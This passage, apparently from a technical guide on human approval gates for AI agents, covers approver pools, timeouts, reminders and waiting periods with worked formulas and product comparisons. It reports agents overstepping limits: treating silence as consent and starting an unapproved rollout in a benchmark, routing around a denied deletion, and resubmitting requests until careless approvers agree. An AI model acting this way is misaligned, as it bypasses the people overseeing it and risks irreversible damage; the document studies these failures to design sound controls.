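| Any of five people | 2 | 27 minutes |
| Any of four people, because the fifth started the agent | 2 | 35 minutes |
| Three engineers and two data owners, with one answer needed from each group | 2 | 38 minutes |

Two approvals from the pool arrive in less than half the time it takes one named person to reply. The last row applies to the split of roles suggested earlier, in which an engineer and someone from the team that owns the data both review a deletion. Requiring both roles adds only 11 minutes to the 27, as long as each group has more than one member.

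Real pools are probably slower than the formula predicts, and the gap may be widest for large pools. When five people get the same email, each can assume that someone else will deal with it. Cymek's 2018 experiments found a similar effect in shared checking, but they didn't measure reply times to approval requests, so the size of the delay is unknown. To cancel the pool's advantage, its members' average reply time would have to rise from 60 to 200 minutes. Getting two answers from the pool would then take as long as getting them from two named people who still averaged 60.

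Colleagues are also often unavailable at the same time, because they go to the same meetings and sleep at the same hours, and a bigger pool doesn't help if everyone in it is away. Reviewing a deletion takes more than a few seconds, too. If opening and reading the request takes 10 of the 60 minutes, the pool shortens only the other 50, and two answers take about 33 minutes.

If two of the five members never answer, the expected time rises from 27 to 50 minutes. Administrators can find inactive approvers by running test approvals, a feature introduced in AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026). AWS labels an approver inactive after two or more sessions without a response.

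Getting answers faster this way also takes more of the approvers' attention. If all five people read each of the day's 4 hard-to-undo requests, they do 20 reviews to produce 8 useful answers. Doubling the pool to ten would in theory save another 14 minutes, but it would also double the reading and give an attacker more accounts to try. A company with a big staff should probably keep the pool small and use a rota to set who is expected to answer.

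### What the agent may do while it waits

If the agent stopped for each of the 4 hard-to-undo requests, it would be idle for 4 × 27 = 108 minutes a day under the same assumptions. Asynchronous approval can recover most of that time, but only if the agent has work that doesn't depend on the answers.

While a request is pending, the agent can test each step by asking whether it would still be right if the approvers said no. If the request is to delete the customer database, the agent can patch other servers, test the backup or draft a report on storage costs. It shouldn't redirect the programs that read the database, cancel the storage contract or tell customers that their data is gone. Those steps presume approval, and some would do damage even if the database were never deleted. The agent also shouldn't look for another way to get the same result, such as deleting the tables one by one. The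 gate can enforce part of this by blocking the agent's other changes to the same database until the request closes, which also makes the approval less likely to be out of date.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that need missing information from the same person and share that person's attention. An agent with plenty of work that doesn't depend on the answer can be better off asking early, because the person can answer while the agent keeps working. In simulations, a method that accounted for how the agents' questions delayed each other reduced costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three simpler rules. The agents could also search for the missing information themselves, which doesn't work for approvals. But the advice to ask early still applies, as does the option of withdrawing a question. An agent that no longer needs to delete the database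 should cancel its request before anyone spends time on it.

The earlier an agent requests approval, the more time the facts have to change before the action runs. An approval requested hours before the agent is ready to act may fail the recheck.

An agent may also treat silence as approval. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong et al., 2026) tested this as part of a benchmark of 12 models in simulated workplaces. In 67 of the scenarios, the agent had to leave a decision to a person who was late or unavailable. Another model played a user who pressed the agent to go ahead, for example by claiming that silence meant consent. Each scenario ran twice, once with a prompt telling the agent it was trusted to work independently and once with a prompt warning it about acting outside its role.

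In one run, a release manager hadn't yet approved an urgent software update. The user pointed out that the release window was closing and the tests looked good. The agent recorded the release as approved, then started the rollout after the user pressed it again.

On average, the agents made an unauthorised decision in 15.9% of these runs, according to one of the four models that judged the results. The rate was 71.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and 56% for Doubao-Seed-1.6, but zero for GLM-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The problem was less common than most of the others in the benchmark, where the average failure rate was 47.1%.

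The simulated user also used urgency and other kinds of pressure, so the 15.9% doesn't only measure whether agents treat silence as consent. Automated judging adds some uncertainty. When Jia and colleagues had people check a sample of runs from the whole benchmark, individual reviewers agreed with the main judge, a different model, 78% of the time. Some of the tested models are also old, such as Llama-3.3-70B from 2024.

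*DelegationBench* (2026) tested models without that pressure and found a much lower figure. The models received a written policy and a task, and they acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. The two tests used different models and tasks, so pressure may not explain the whole gap. But users commonly have deadlines, and a policy shouldn't depend on the agent resisting that pressure.

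In the simulated workplaces, the agent could call the forbidden tool at any time. A gate outside the model would have held the release until the manager answered, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from telling other teams the release was approved unless messages also went through the gate. The "pending" reply should therefore state that nobody has approved the action yet, that silence will count as a refusal, and that the agent must not take or announce any step that depends on approval.

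## Setting the timeout that rejects unanswered requests

Some approval requests never get an answer, so a policy has to specify how long to wait for one and what happens to the request after that.

### Why silence should mean rejection

If unanswered requests were approved by default, every request sent to an approver on holiday would run. Let a be the share of requests that nobody answers in time, and m₂ the share of harmful requests that both approvers miss when they do answer. Rejection by default lets through (1 − a)m₂ of the harmful requests. Approval by default lets through a + (1 − a)m₂, because every unanswered request runs. If a is 20% and m₂ is 12%, these shares are 9.6% with rejection and 29.6% with approval.

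An attacker could make a request much more likely to go unanswered. Someone who plants text that leads the agent to propose a deletion may also be able to choose when the agent reads it, and would probably choose a time when approvers are asleep, such as 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If the timeout rejects unanswered requests, the request expires and the deletion doesn't run.

Rejecting unanswered requests also reveals when approvers have stopped reading them, because work stops and someone complains. If unanswered requests are approved instead, work continues and the company may not notice for months.

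The drawback is that most of the requests stopped this way are harmless. In the running example, letting an unread, hard-to-undo request run has an expected loss of $2,000, so approval by default would be cheaper only if a delay cost more than about $2,000. For a production change that engineers can roll back, the expected loss was $25, and a delay could easily cost more. But a change that is allowed to run when nobody answers doesn't really need approval. The policy should list it as needing only a notice, so that an auditor doesn't count it as reviewed.

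### When doing nothing causes the harm

Sometimes doing nothing is the dangerous choice. Suppose the agent detects someone using a stolen password to copy customer records and asks for permission to delete the account. If the request expires, the copying continues.

Running whatever the agent proposed is still a poor default, because the agent may be wrong about the theft. The gate should instead put the system into a safe, easily reversed state that people chose in advance, for example by suspending the account for an hour and phoning the engineer on call. The people who write the policy should give this fallback as many approvals as the full action would need, so that it doesn't weaken dual control. A fixed rule based on measurements should determine when the fallback applies, because an agent that could declare an emergency itself could bypass the timeout.

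In an example from HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, a guide for agents that can control factory equipment, an agent asks to stop a production line after a failed quality check. If nobody answers within 10 minutes, the agent cancels the stop and the line keeps running. This default is reasonable if the factory can scrap faulty goods later, but not if the failed check concerns the pressure in a tank. A safe default might be to slow the line or set its output aside until somebody arrives.

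### How long existing products wait

Existing products allow between five minutes and a month for an answer. Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management handles employees' requests to switch on an administrator role. *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* gives the same limit for roles that control Azure cloud resources as for administrator roles. GitHub lets a company require a reviewer before a job deploys software, and *Add a manual approval action to a stage* covers a similar step in AWS's release service, CodePipeline. The table gives the limits in the companies' documentation.

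| System | Time allowed | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| HiveMQ, "supervised" actions | 5 minutes unless the company changes it | The action runs, unless the company chose otherwise |
| HiveMQ, "controlled" actions | 5 minutes unless the company changes it; 10 in the example | The action doesn't run, if the company follows the recommended setting |
| AWS Multi-party approval | 24 hours | Counts as a rejection |
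| Microsoft Privileged Identity Management | 24 hours, which customers can't change | The employee has to submit a new request |
| AWS CodePipeline | 7 days | Counts as a failed step, and the release stops |
| Cloudflare's sample code | 7 days, as an example value | The timeout sample stops with an error |
| GitHub deployment reviews | 30 days | The job fails |
| Anthropic's agent toolkit | No limit | The agent stays paused |

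A five-minute timeout works only if somebody is watching a screen. A 24-hour timeout works only if approvers check every day, including weekends, because a request made at 5 p.m. on Friday expires at 5 p.m. on Saturday. This is easier to manage at Microsoft, where the first approver to answer settles the request, than at AWS, where several may have to agree. A seven-day timeout always includes every weekday, though some may be public holidays. A 30-day timeout is longer than most people's vacations, but the system may have changed a good deal by the time the approver releases software into it.

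AWS allows 24 hours for approvals involving its backup vaults and seven days for releases. Its Systems Manager service has a default of seven days, which customers can extend to 30. Even one company has no standard timeout, so copying a number from a product makes little sense unless the action is similar.

Two of the rows need testing before anyone relies on them. HiveMQ describes a controlled action as one that never runs without an answer, but the setting for controlled actions also accepts "continue", which is the default. A company should therefore set "reject" explicitly. HiveMQ also suggests a short timeout followed by "continue" for agents that run overnight, but only where an unapproved run is tolerable.

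In Cloudflare's guide, the sample that handles timeouts stops if the answer is empty. It includes a message that the request is going to a manager, but it doesn't send the request to one. The guide's basic expense-claim sample processes the claim without checking for an empty answer. Anyone who copies it should find out what happens after seven days without an answer.

Having no timeout is worse than having a poorly chosen one. AWS lists approval workflows without timeouts among common mistakes because the agent can stall indefinitely. Late approvals are also a problem. Hemo, in *Auto-Expire long-pending SSA Approvals*, asked the software company Port to add a time limit because they can trigger actions that are no longer relevant. A commenter on that post wrote that managers could deploy old code by approving an old request, and mentioned requests from a year ago. This evidence comes from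 a customer forum, but the problem is easy to believe.

### The lower bound: when nearly everyone has answered

A timeout has a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, A, is the time by which nearly all genuine requests have their answers. The upper bound, B, is the time after which the facts behind the request may well have changed. The timeout T should satisfy

A ≤ T ≤ B.

A can come from the reply times assumed earlier, which are independent, exponentially distributed and 60 minutes long on average. Let u be the chance that one person still hasn't replied after t minutes, so that u = e^(−t/60). A request that needs two answers from five people is incomplete if nobody has replied, which has probability u⁵, or if exactly one person has, which has probability 5(1 − u)u⁴. The share of requests that are complete by time t is therefore

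1 − u⁵ − 5(1 − u)u⁴ = 1 − 5u⁴ + 4u⁵.

After one hour, u is 0.368 and 93.5% of requests are complete. After two hours, u is 0.135 and 99.85% are complete. With four such requests a day, a one-hour timeout would close about one unfinished request every four working days, and a two-hour timeout would close about one every eight months. The next table applies the same calculation and assumptions to other groups.

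| Who can answer | Complete in 1 hour | Complete in 2 hours | Time until 99% are complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of five people | 93.5% | 99.85% | 1.5 hours |
| Any two of four, because the fifth started the agent | 85.6% | 99.1% | 2.0 hours |
| One of three engineers and one of two data owners | 82.2% | 97.9% | 2.3 hours |
| Any two of three people | 69.4% | 95.0% | 2.8 hours |
| Two named people | 40.0% | 74.8% | 5.3 hours |

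The differences are much larger here than for average times. A timeout has to allow for the slowest requests, and in a small group one slow person can hold up the answer.

Real replies probably include more stragglers than an exponential distribution, in which the slowest quarter of replies starts at twice the median. Meta (2022) found that code changes waited a median of a few hours for review, but the slowest quarter started at as much as a day. Code review differs from approving an agent's action, but both compete with the reviewer's other work.

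Once a company has records, it should take A from them instead of from the formula. But if the gate closes requests after two hours, the records will not include any answer that took three. One solution is to let people answer an expired request without releasing the action, so that the log shows how many answers came just too late.

### Nights, weekends and time zones

Suppose all five approvers work from nine to five, Monday to Friday, in the same time zone, and answer requests only during those hours. Requests arrive evenly through the working day. A request made at 16:30 has a 65% chance of getting two answers by 17:00. Otherwise, the two-hour timeout rejects it at 18:30. Over the whole day, 5.7% of requests expire, compared with 0.15% when approvers could answer at any hour.

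If the agent makes requests evenly around the clock, seven days a week, about 73% expire. A timeout of a few hours can't fix this, because giving every request two working hours would require a timeout of 18 hours over a weeknight, 66 hours over a weekend, and 90 hours if Monday is a public holiday.

Chen, Rigby and Nagappan (2022) found in *Understanding Why We Cannot Model How Long a Code Review Will Take* that the day of the week was the strongest predictor of how long a code change at Meta would wait for review. After they removed weekends, the remaining features, including the size of the change and the number of meetings the reviewers had, had little predictive power. A policy can therefore use a simple threshold that takes account of the calendar, without a model to predict each reply.

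Approvers in two time zones cover more of the day, but fewer of them are at work at any one time. If three of the five worked in London and two in San Francisco, which is usually eight hours behind, the two offices would together cover 16 hours each weekday. But each request needs two answers, and London would have only three people to give them and San Francisco only two people. The time until 99% of requests are complete would therefore rise from 1.5 hours to 2.8 hours in London and 5.3 hours in San Francisco. Requests that one office starts and the other finishes would fall in between.

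### The upper bound: when the facts may have changed

To estimate B, someone has to identify which fact behind the approval is likely to change first, and how often it changes. For an old customer database, that fact might be whether anyone has started using the database again. If relevant changes happen at random times, once every 100 hours on average, the chance of one within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/100), which reaches 5% after about five hours. If 5% is the most the company will accept, B is five hours.

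HiveMQ gives another reason to cap the timeout for agents that run on a schedule. If the timeout is longer than the interval between runs, requests from several runs can be open at once, and the approver may have to work out which one is current.

For the database deletion in the running example, which needs one engineer and one data owner, A is 2.3 hours and B is five hours. A four-hour timeout falls between the two and leaves some room for replies slower than the formula predicts. If the formula's assumptions held, only about one request in 3,000 would expire.

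Approvers need four working hours to answer a request, but the facts behind it are reliable for only five hours, including hours at night, when customers and other programs keep changing the system. A request made on Friday evening has to stay open for 68 hours to get its four working hours, so no timeout can meet both limits. In such cases, the company can add approvers so that answers arrive sooner, or recheck the facts so that the request can safely stay open longer.

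Enlarging the pool helps only if the new people work at different hours, and it weakens the protection against stolen accounts.

Rechecking usually takes less work. The gate counts the timeout only during staffed hours, then rechecks the listed facts when the approvers return and shows them the current values. It can recheck only the facts that somebody listed. If the task isn't urgent, the agent can also hold its request until Monday morning, and work on an old database can normally wait that long. A waiting period between the two approvals would raise the timeout's lower bound further.

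A blocking request to someone at the keyboard needs a much shorter limit. With the 30-second average assumed earlier, a five-minute timeout would almost never cut off a person who was there. If the timeout expires, the person has probably left, and the gate can send the request to the pool instead of leaving the agent idle.

### How long an approval stays valid

How long approvers have to decide and how long their approval stays valid are separate settings. Microsoft gives approvers 24 hours to answer, and the access they grant has its own duration, five and a half hours in the sample request. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes no limit on how long an approval stays valid. The job goes ahead once a reviewer has approved it and any other rules have passed.

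A second limit matters little when the gate runs the action immediately after the last approval, but the action may have to wait for a maintenance window or for other work to finish. GitLab's *MR Cycle Time Track*, a plan for speeding up the company's code reviews, puts the time between approval and merge at about 12.5 hours.

Let V be how long an approval stays valid after the last approver answers. An approver who answered as soon as the request opened may have judged facts that are T + V old when the action runs, so T + V should stay below B. With a timeout of four hours and a B of five hours, V should be less than one hour. This limit is still needed despite the check just before the action runs, because an approver's reasons for agreeing may depend on things the gate can't check, such as a plan to move customers to a new system that week.

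If the action has to wait for Saturday night, the approvers should approve a specific period, such as 22:00 to 23:00. The gate then checks the facts when the period begins. If the action doesn't happen during that period, the gate cancels the request and records the reason. It shouldn't log the request as expired, because the approvers did answer.

### Reminders and escalation

The best evidence on reminders comes from *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020), which reports a randomised trial in 147 of Microsoft's code repositories. When a pull request, which is a proposed code change awaiting review, took longer than predicted, the trial software sent nothing, a plain reminder, or a reminder naming the person who was holding up the change. The reminder that named someone was not sent if anybody had recently worked on the request.

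| Reminder | Overdue pull requests | Average time from opening to closing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,856 | 197.2 hours |
| Plain | 4,117 | 112.6 hours |
| Aimed at the person holding up the change | 4,383 | 77.7 hours |

Of the developers who rated the reminders, 53% marked the plain version as unhelpful, compared with about 20% for the version that named someone. One author complained of getting a reminder when the reviewer was causing the delay, and another developer got one while on vacation.

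The effect is large, but part of it may not carry over to approvals. These requests had been open for days, and only 27% of those that got a reminder closed within a day of getting it. A reminder about a request with a four-hour timeout has much less time to work. Maddila and colleagues also didn't measure whether people reviewed less carefully after a reminder, though they said some might rush.

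A similar tool at Meta had a smaller effect, cutting the average wait by 7% and the share of changes that waited more than three days by 12%. The averages aren't comparable, since Meta counted all changes and Microsoft only overdue ones. To detect rushed reviews, Meta also records how long reviewers spend looking at each change. If a company's approvers start answering sooner but also spend less time looking at each request, the reminders may be leading them to approve requests without properly reviewing them.

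Naming a person seems to help even before a request is late. Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested this at Meta on changes that had only a team as reviewer. For some authors, the software also picked one suitable person at random, and the time in review fell by 11.6%, with no sign that reviewers rushed. This shows roughly how much delay occurs when everyone expects someone else to answer. This delay is too small to cancel the advantage of asking a pool. The gate can notify all the approvers and name the two who should answer.

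In the running example, the gate could send one reminder after an hour, when 6.5% of requests to any two of five people would still be open, and bring in substitutes after 90 minutes, when 1% would still be open. It would then send one reminder every four working days and bring in substitutes about once every five weeks, which is rare enough for people to take both seriously. Chen and colleagues advise sending reminders near the start of the workday, and sooner on Fridays so that requests don't wait all weekend.

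Escalation should change who receives the request without making it easier to approve, so the request should still need two approvals. AWS suggests notifying secondary reviewers or management. A manager who doesn't know the database is a poor substitute for an engineer who does, so the policy should name substitutes in advance and hold them to the same rules as other approvers.

### What the agent does after a request expires

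When a request expires, the agent should tell the person it works for that nobody approved the action and that it hasn't happened. The agent still must not seek the same result another way after the request closes.

Anthropic notes that its model may adjust its approach after a denial, and a reply that says only "denied" could lead it to try a different command. A better reply would say, "This request expired without enough approvals. The database hasn't changed. Don't try to delete or empty it by other means." Since the model might not follow this instruction, the gate should also keep blocking other destructive calls to the same database until a person lifts the block or approves a new request.

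The agent also needs a limit on how often it can resubmit an unanswered request. Silence sometimes means that an approver read the request, felt unsure and left it for somebody else. If the agent keeps resubmitting, it may eventually reach two people who are less careful. Suppose each pair of approvers misses 12% of harmful requests, and a different pair judges the request independently each time. The chance that a harmful request is approved within three attempts is then 1 − 0.88³, or 32%. With only five approvers, the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, so the chance would be lower, but every attempt adds some risk and takes up approvers' attention.

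One resubmission is enough for most legitimate requests. The agent should send it during staffed hours, with current facts and a link to the expired request. If the second request also expires, a person should find out why before anyone submits it again. After an explicit rejection, the agent shouldn't resubmit unless a person has changed the request. The gate has to count attempts by action and target, because an agent could otherwise reset the count by rewording its explanation.

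### How a bad timeout shows in the records

AWS recommends logging when each approver received the notification and when they answered. Those times and the reason each request closed are enough to tell most problems apart.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Many answers arrive shortly after requests expire | The timeout is too short | Lengthen it, if the facts stay reliable for long enough |
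| Requests expire, then pass quickly when the agent resubmits them | The timeout is too short, or the first attempt came at a bad hour | Compare the times of day before changing the length |
| Expiries cluster at night and on Fridays | Nobody is on duty | Count staffed hours, or add approvers elsewhere |
| Many answers arrive in the last few minutes | People act only when the deadline is close | Send the reminder earlier, and check how long they spend reading |
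| The gate cancels many approved actions because facts have changed | The timeout or the validity period is too long | Shorten whichever accounts for most of the delay |
| Agents withdraw many old requests that they no longer need | The timeout is too long, or agents ask too early | Shorten it, or have agents ask nearer the time |

With four requests a day and a timeout of four working hours, the formula predicts about one expired request every three years for the engineer and data owner, so even two in a month would be a reason to check the assumptions. People may be replying more slowly than expected, or one of the two data owners may have changed jobs without anyone updating the pool.

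## Requiring a wait before the second approval

With a waiting period, an engineer might approve the database deletion at 10:00, for example, but the data owner's approval wouldn't count until noon. This delays every request by two hours, although 199 of every 200 are harmless under the running example's assumptions. The wait is therefore justified only if it achieves something that a quick second approval wouldn't.

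### How the wait differs from other delays

Several products have delays that look similar. GitHub's *Deployments and environments* describes a wait timer of one minute to 30 days for jobs that deploy software. The timer starts when the job is triggered. A reviewer can approve the job in the first minute, and it then runs when the timer ends, with no further review. GitHub requires only one approval, even if the company lists six reviewers, so there is no second approval to delay.

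Other systems delay the action after everyone has approved it. A customer who asks AWS to delete an encryption key has to wait between 7 and 30 days. Nobody can use the key during that time, but the customer can still cancel the deletion. On some blockchains, a program called a timelock holds an approved change for a fixed time, often a day or two, so that users who dislike the change can take their money out first. A cancelling window is much shorter, like the few seconds an email program gives the sender to take back a message, so it helps only with mistakes that someone notices almost at once.

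| Delay | When the clock starts | If nobody does anything more |
|---|---|---|
| Wait between two approvals | At the first approval | The action doesn't run |
| GitHub's wait timer | When something triggers the job | The job runs, if a reviewer has already approved it |
| Delay after all approvals | At the last approval | The action runs |
| Cancelling window | When the user confirms the action | The action runs |

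The last column shows the main reason to put the wait between the approvals. Somebody still has to agree after the time has passed, so a request that nobody answers is still rejected. If the wait came after both approvals, the deletion would go ahead even if the one person who would have objected was on holiday.

### What a wait can achieve, and what that requires

During the wait, someone may learn of a problem that neither approver knew about. For example, the finance team might see that an agent has asked to delete a database the team uses for the quarterly accounts. This works only if the gate notifies people who could know of a problem, and if they are at work during the wait and able to stop the request. Notifying only the two approvers achieves little, because they may both be missing the same information. The gate could instead notify everyone who has opened the database in the past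 year and give each a button that pauses the request until a person has dealt with the objection.

That notice should go out when the request opens, so that it doesn't reveal the first verdict, and should say only that the deletion may happen later that day. Objections can also come from software. In Fatmi's design, new information about the system's state can settle a paused action, just as a person's answer can.

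The company can also find problems sooner by cutting off access to the database without deleting it. Engineers call this a scream test because anyone who still needs the database will complain. Cutting off access is reversible but could affect customers, so it needs one approver under the earlier checks. The first approval can cover it if the request includes the cutoff.

A wait can also let pressure fade. An engineer who approves a deletion at 17:55 because a manager wants it done by 18:00 might refuse the next morning. This only helps if the gate lets people withdraw an approval during the wait. A wait also makes an attack harder, because an attacker with a stolen login has to go undetected for longer.

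The remaining argument for a wait is that it may make the second judgement less dependent on the first. Two people who have just heard the same explanation in the same meeting may well make the same mistake. The best evidence that time helps comes from experiments in which one person answers the same questions twice. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which the psychologists Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions, then asked for a second guess at each, either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging the two guesses reduced the mean squared error of the first by about 8% when the second was immediate and by about 18% after three weeks. Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment and also found that averaging helped in both cases.

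In a newer study, however, a delay didn't help. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) tested people who judged three times whether pairs of photos showed the same person, either in one session or over three weeks. Combining a person's three answers improved accuracy equally well in both cases, and combining answers from different people helped more. A policy that already uses two people who can't see each other's answers has most of this benefit, and an extra hour or two probably adds little. Waiting also doesn't correct a lasting false belief, like the one all three people at Citibank had about their payment software.

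### Apple's hour between two checks

Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes the closest working example, a setting that protects against a thief who has the phone and knows its passcode. If the phone is away from familiar places such as home or work, anyone who wants to change the owner's Apple account password must pass a face or fingerprint check, wait an hour and pass another. The hour gives the owner time to mark the phone as lost and secure the account.

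This meets the conditions for an objection without any notification, because the owner is likely to notice that the phone is gone. An approval request has no such visible sign, so the gate has to notify people.

Apple requires the one-hour wait for changing the passcode, signing out of the account, adding a face or fingerprint, and turning off the protection itself. Erasing the phone, though destructive, takes only one biometric check and no wait. The delayed actions are mostly ones that could shut the owner out or weaken the phone's security. A company could similarly reserve waits for actions that would stop people from intervening later, such as deleting backups. It should also require a wait before anyone shortens or removes the waiting period.

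The phone may end the one-hour wait early if it detects that it has reached a familiar place. An approval gate could end its wait early once everyone it notified has replied that they don't object.

Unlike dual control, Apple's process has the same person pass both checks. They confirm who is holding the phone, not whether the change is a good idea. Apple (2025) says the delay provides "the highest level of security in the industry" when someone steals a phone. Figures on how many thieves it has stopped would be better evidence than the company's own assessment.

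The drawbacks are easier to see. The University System of New Hampshire's support page *Security Delays with Stolen Device Protection* warns that the one-hour wait also holds up owners who are only trying to fix a problem, for example by signing out of an account and back in. Help desk staff may be unable to properly fix a phone that has the protection switched on.

### When UK banks can hold a payment

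Fraudsters often persuade people to send them money, so the bank receives a genuine instruction from its customer. Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks and other payment firms hold such a payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, explains that the bank must have reasonable grounds, by the end of the next business day after receiving the order, to suspect fraud by someone other than the customer. The fact that a payment is unusual isn't sufficient grounds by itself.

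The bank may use the time only to find out whether it should make the payment, by contacting the customer or others such as the police. It must tell the customer about the delay, the reason and anything it needs from them, unless it suspects the customer of taking part in the fraud or the law forbids it. Once it establishes that the payment should go ahead, it must pay immediately rather than wait until the fourth day. It must also cover any interest or charges that the delay causes the customer, which gives it a reason not to hold payments carelessly.

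Some firms pointed out in the consultation that a customer who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. They wanted to use the delay to talk such customers out of paying, and the final guidance confirms that the rules don't prevent this. The bank can then actively reduce the pressure on the customer during the wait.

These rules are a good model for an agent policy because they give the wait a purpose, require a notice and end the wait once it has served its purpose. They also apply only to suspicious payments, whereas a fixed waiting period delays every request of a given type. They are less useful as evidence of results, because in November 2024 the FCA was still planning how to collect data on their effects. It expected firms to record the reason for each delay, its length, the payment's value and whether they eventually made the payment. A company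 could keep the same records for its agents' requests.

### Experiments that make people pause

Psychologists have tested whether people rely less on a machine's mistaken advice when the design makes them think first, an approach called cognitive forcing. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time. Some people saw its advice immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or first give their own answer, which they could then revise.

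| When the AI was wrong | Chose the AI's ingredient | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the advice immediately | 64% | 8% |
| People in the three forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| People without an AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The forcing designs helped, but people who used them still did worse than people who had no AI. The figures combine all three designs, which didn't differ significantly from each other, so they don't isolate the effect of the 30-second wait. That wait also came before the advice, which gave people time to form their own opinion, whereas an approver who reads the agent's proposal and then waits two hours has already seen the advice.

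Later results are mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several designs on people reviewing AI-generated plans and drafts. Participants missed errors most often with a design called "WhatIf" and least often with one called "Assumptions". *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

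The most useful of the newer studies, *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), separates waiting from thinking. People wrote an essay with an AI assistant that at first wouldn't write text for them. In one group, the assistant started writing text once the person had stated a position and an argument for it. In another, it started after the same amount of time as it had for someone in the first group, whatever the person had done by then. Of the 60 people who got access on this timer, 38 hadn't yet written a position and a supporting argument, including 16 who hadn't written anything.

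The group that had to write first was later faster than the timed group at checking AI-written passages, and about as accurate at finding the flawed ones. Su and colleagues recruited the timed group separately, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the 38 people clearly show that people given time to think may not use it to think.

Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make approvers careful either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, but they didn't report approving actions more carefully than the others. When the wait ends, the second approver could therefore be asked who last used the database and what would stop working without it, before seeing the agent's argument for the deletion. Answering takes a minute or two and leaves a record that somebody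 checked.

### What handgun waiting periods show

The largest body of evidence on compulsory waits concerns gun purchases in the United States. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) examines every change in state waiting-period laws from 1970 to 2014. These laws typically make a buyer wait two to seven days for the gun, to give anger and suicidal impulses time to pass.

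Luca and colleagues compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states, allowing for differences in income, alcohol consumption and other factors. Waiting periods were associated with about 17% fewer gun homicides. The estimate was again 17% when they studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait between 1994 and 1998 on 19 states that wouldn't otherwise have had one. Homicides by other means didn't change significantly, which suggests that people didn't simply switch weapons. The main analysis also found 7% to 11% fewer gun suicides, but that result disappeared when they let each state have its own underlying trend.

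A later study, *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024), casts doubt on the homicide result. It examined ten kinds of gun law together, using deaths from 1979 to 2019. Its best estimate for waiting periods was a 1% fall in gun homicides, with a 95% range from a 13% fall to a 14% rise, which excludes a 17% fall. The researchers assumed that large effects are unlikely, which pulls the estimate towards zero, but they chose this method after testing rival methods on simulated data and registered the main analysis in advance. The size of any effect on homicides is still in dispute. For suicides, *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of a reduction.

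Even the larger estimate would be weak evidence about approvals. A gun law makes one buyer wait several days, and nobody makes a second judgement at the end. The wait helps because strong emotions pass, but an engineer reviewing a database deletion is more likely to be busy than angry. The comparison is closest when an approver agrees because someone is pressing for an answer.

No published experiment seems to compare how pairs of approvers handle the same harmful requests with and without a wait between the two approvals. Anyone who adds a waiting period to an agent's policy is therefore relying on argument and on evidence from quite different settings.

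### Calculating the best wait

A company can at least calculate the wait that its own assumptions justify. Let W be the wait in hours, h the hourly rate at which problems are discovered, and c the cost of each hour of delay. As before, p is the chance that a request is harmful, m₂ the chance that both approvers miss the harm, and L the loss if the action runs.

If a hidden problem is equally likely to surface in any hour, the chance that it's still hidden after W hours is e^(−hW). The expected cost of a request is then

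p·m₂·L·e^(−hW) + c·W.

The first term is the expected loss from harm that both approvers miss and nobody discovers during the wait. It falls as W grows, while the second term, the cost of delay, rises. The total is lowest when a little more waiting would save exactly as much as it costs:

h·p·m₂·L·e^(−hW) = c.

Solving for W gives

W = (1/h)·ln(h·p·m₂·L/c).

If h·p·m₂·L/c is 1 or less, even the first minute costs at least as much as it saves, and the best wait is zero.

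In the running example, p·m₂·L is 0.005 × 0.12 × $400,000 = $240 for each hard-to-undo request. If we also assume that h is 0.5 and c is $40, waiting initially saves $120 an hour and costs $40 an hour, so the ratio is 3 and the best wait is 2 × ln 3 = 2.2 hours. By then, two-thirds of the problems that both approvers would miss have been found. The expected loss falls from $240 to $80, the delay costs $88, and the company gains $72 per request.

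That answer depends heavily on h, which hardly any company knows. The table changes h and keeps the other assumptions.

| h, per hour | Average time until a hidden problem surfaces | Best wait | Gain per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 hours | None | $0 |
| 0.2 | 5 hours | 0.9 hours | $4 |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 2.2 hours | $72 |
| 1 | 1 hour | 1.8 hours | $128 |
| 2 | 30 minutes | 1.2 hours | $170 |
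| 10 | 6 minutes | 0.4 hours | $220 |

As h increases, the best wait rises and then falls, because a short wait catches nearly all problems that surface quickly, and waiting for slow ones costs too much. The longest it can be for any h is p·m₂·L/(c·e), where e is about 2.718. In the example this is also 2.2 hours, so a company that knows its costs but not h can rule out anything longer.

Under these assumptions, a wait is worth having only if hidden problems would surface within six hours on average ($240 divided by $40). If the true h were 0.1, a wait of 2.2 hours would lose the company about $41 per request.

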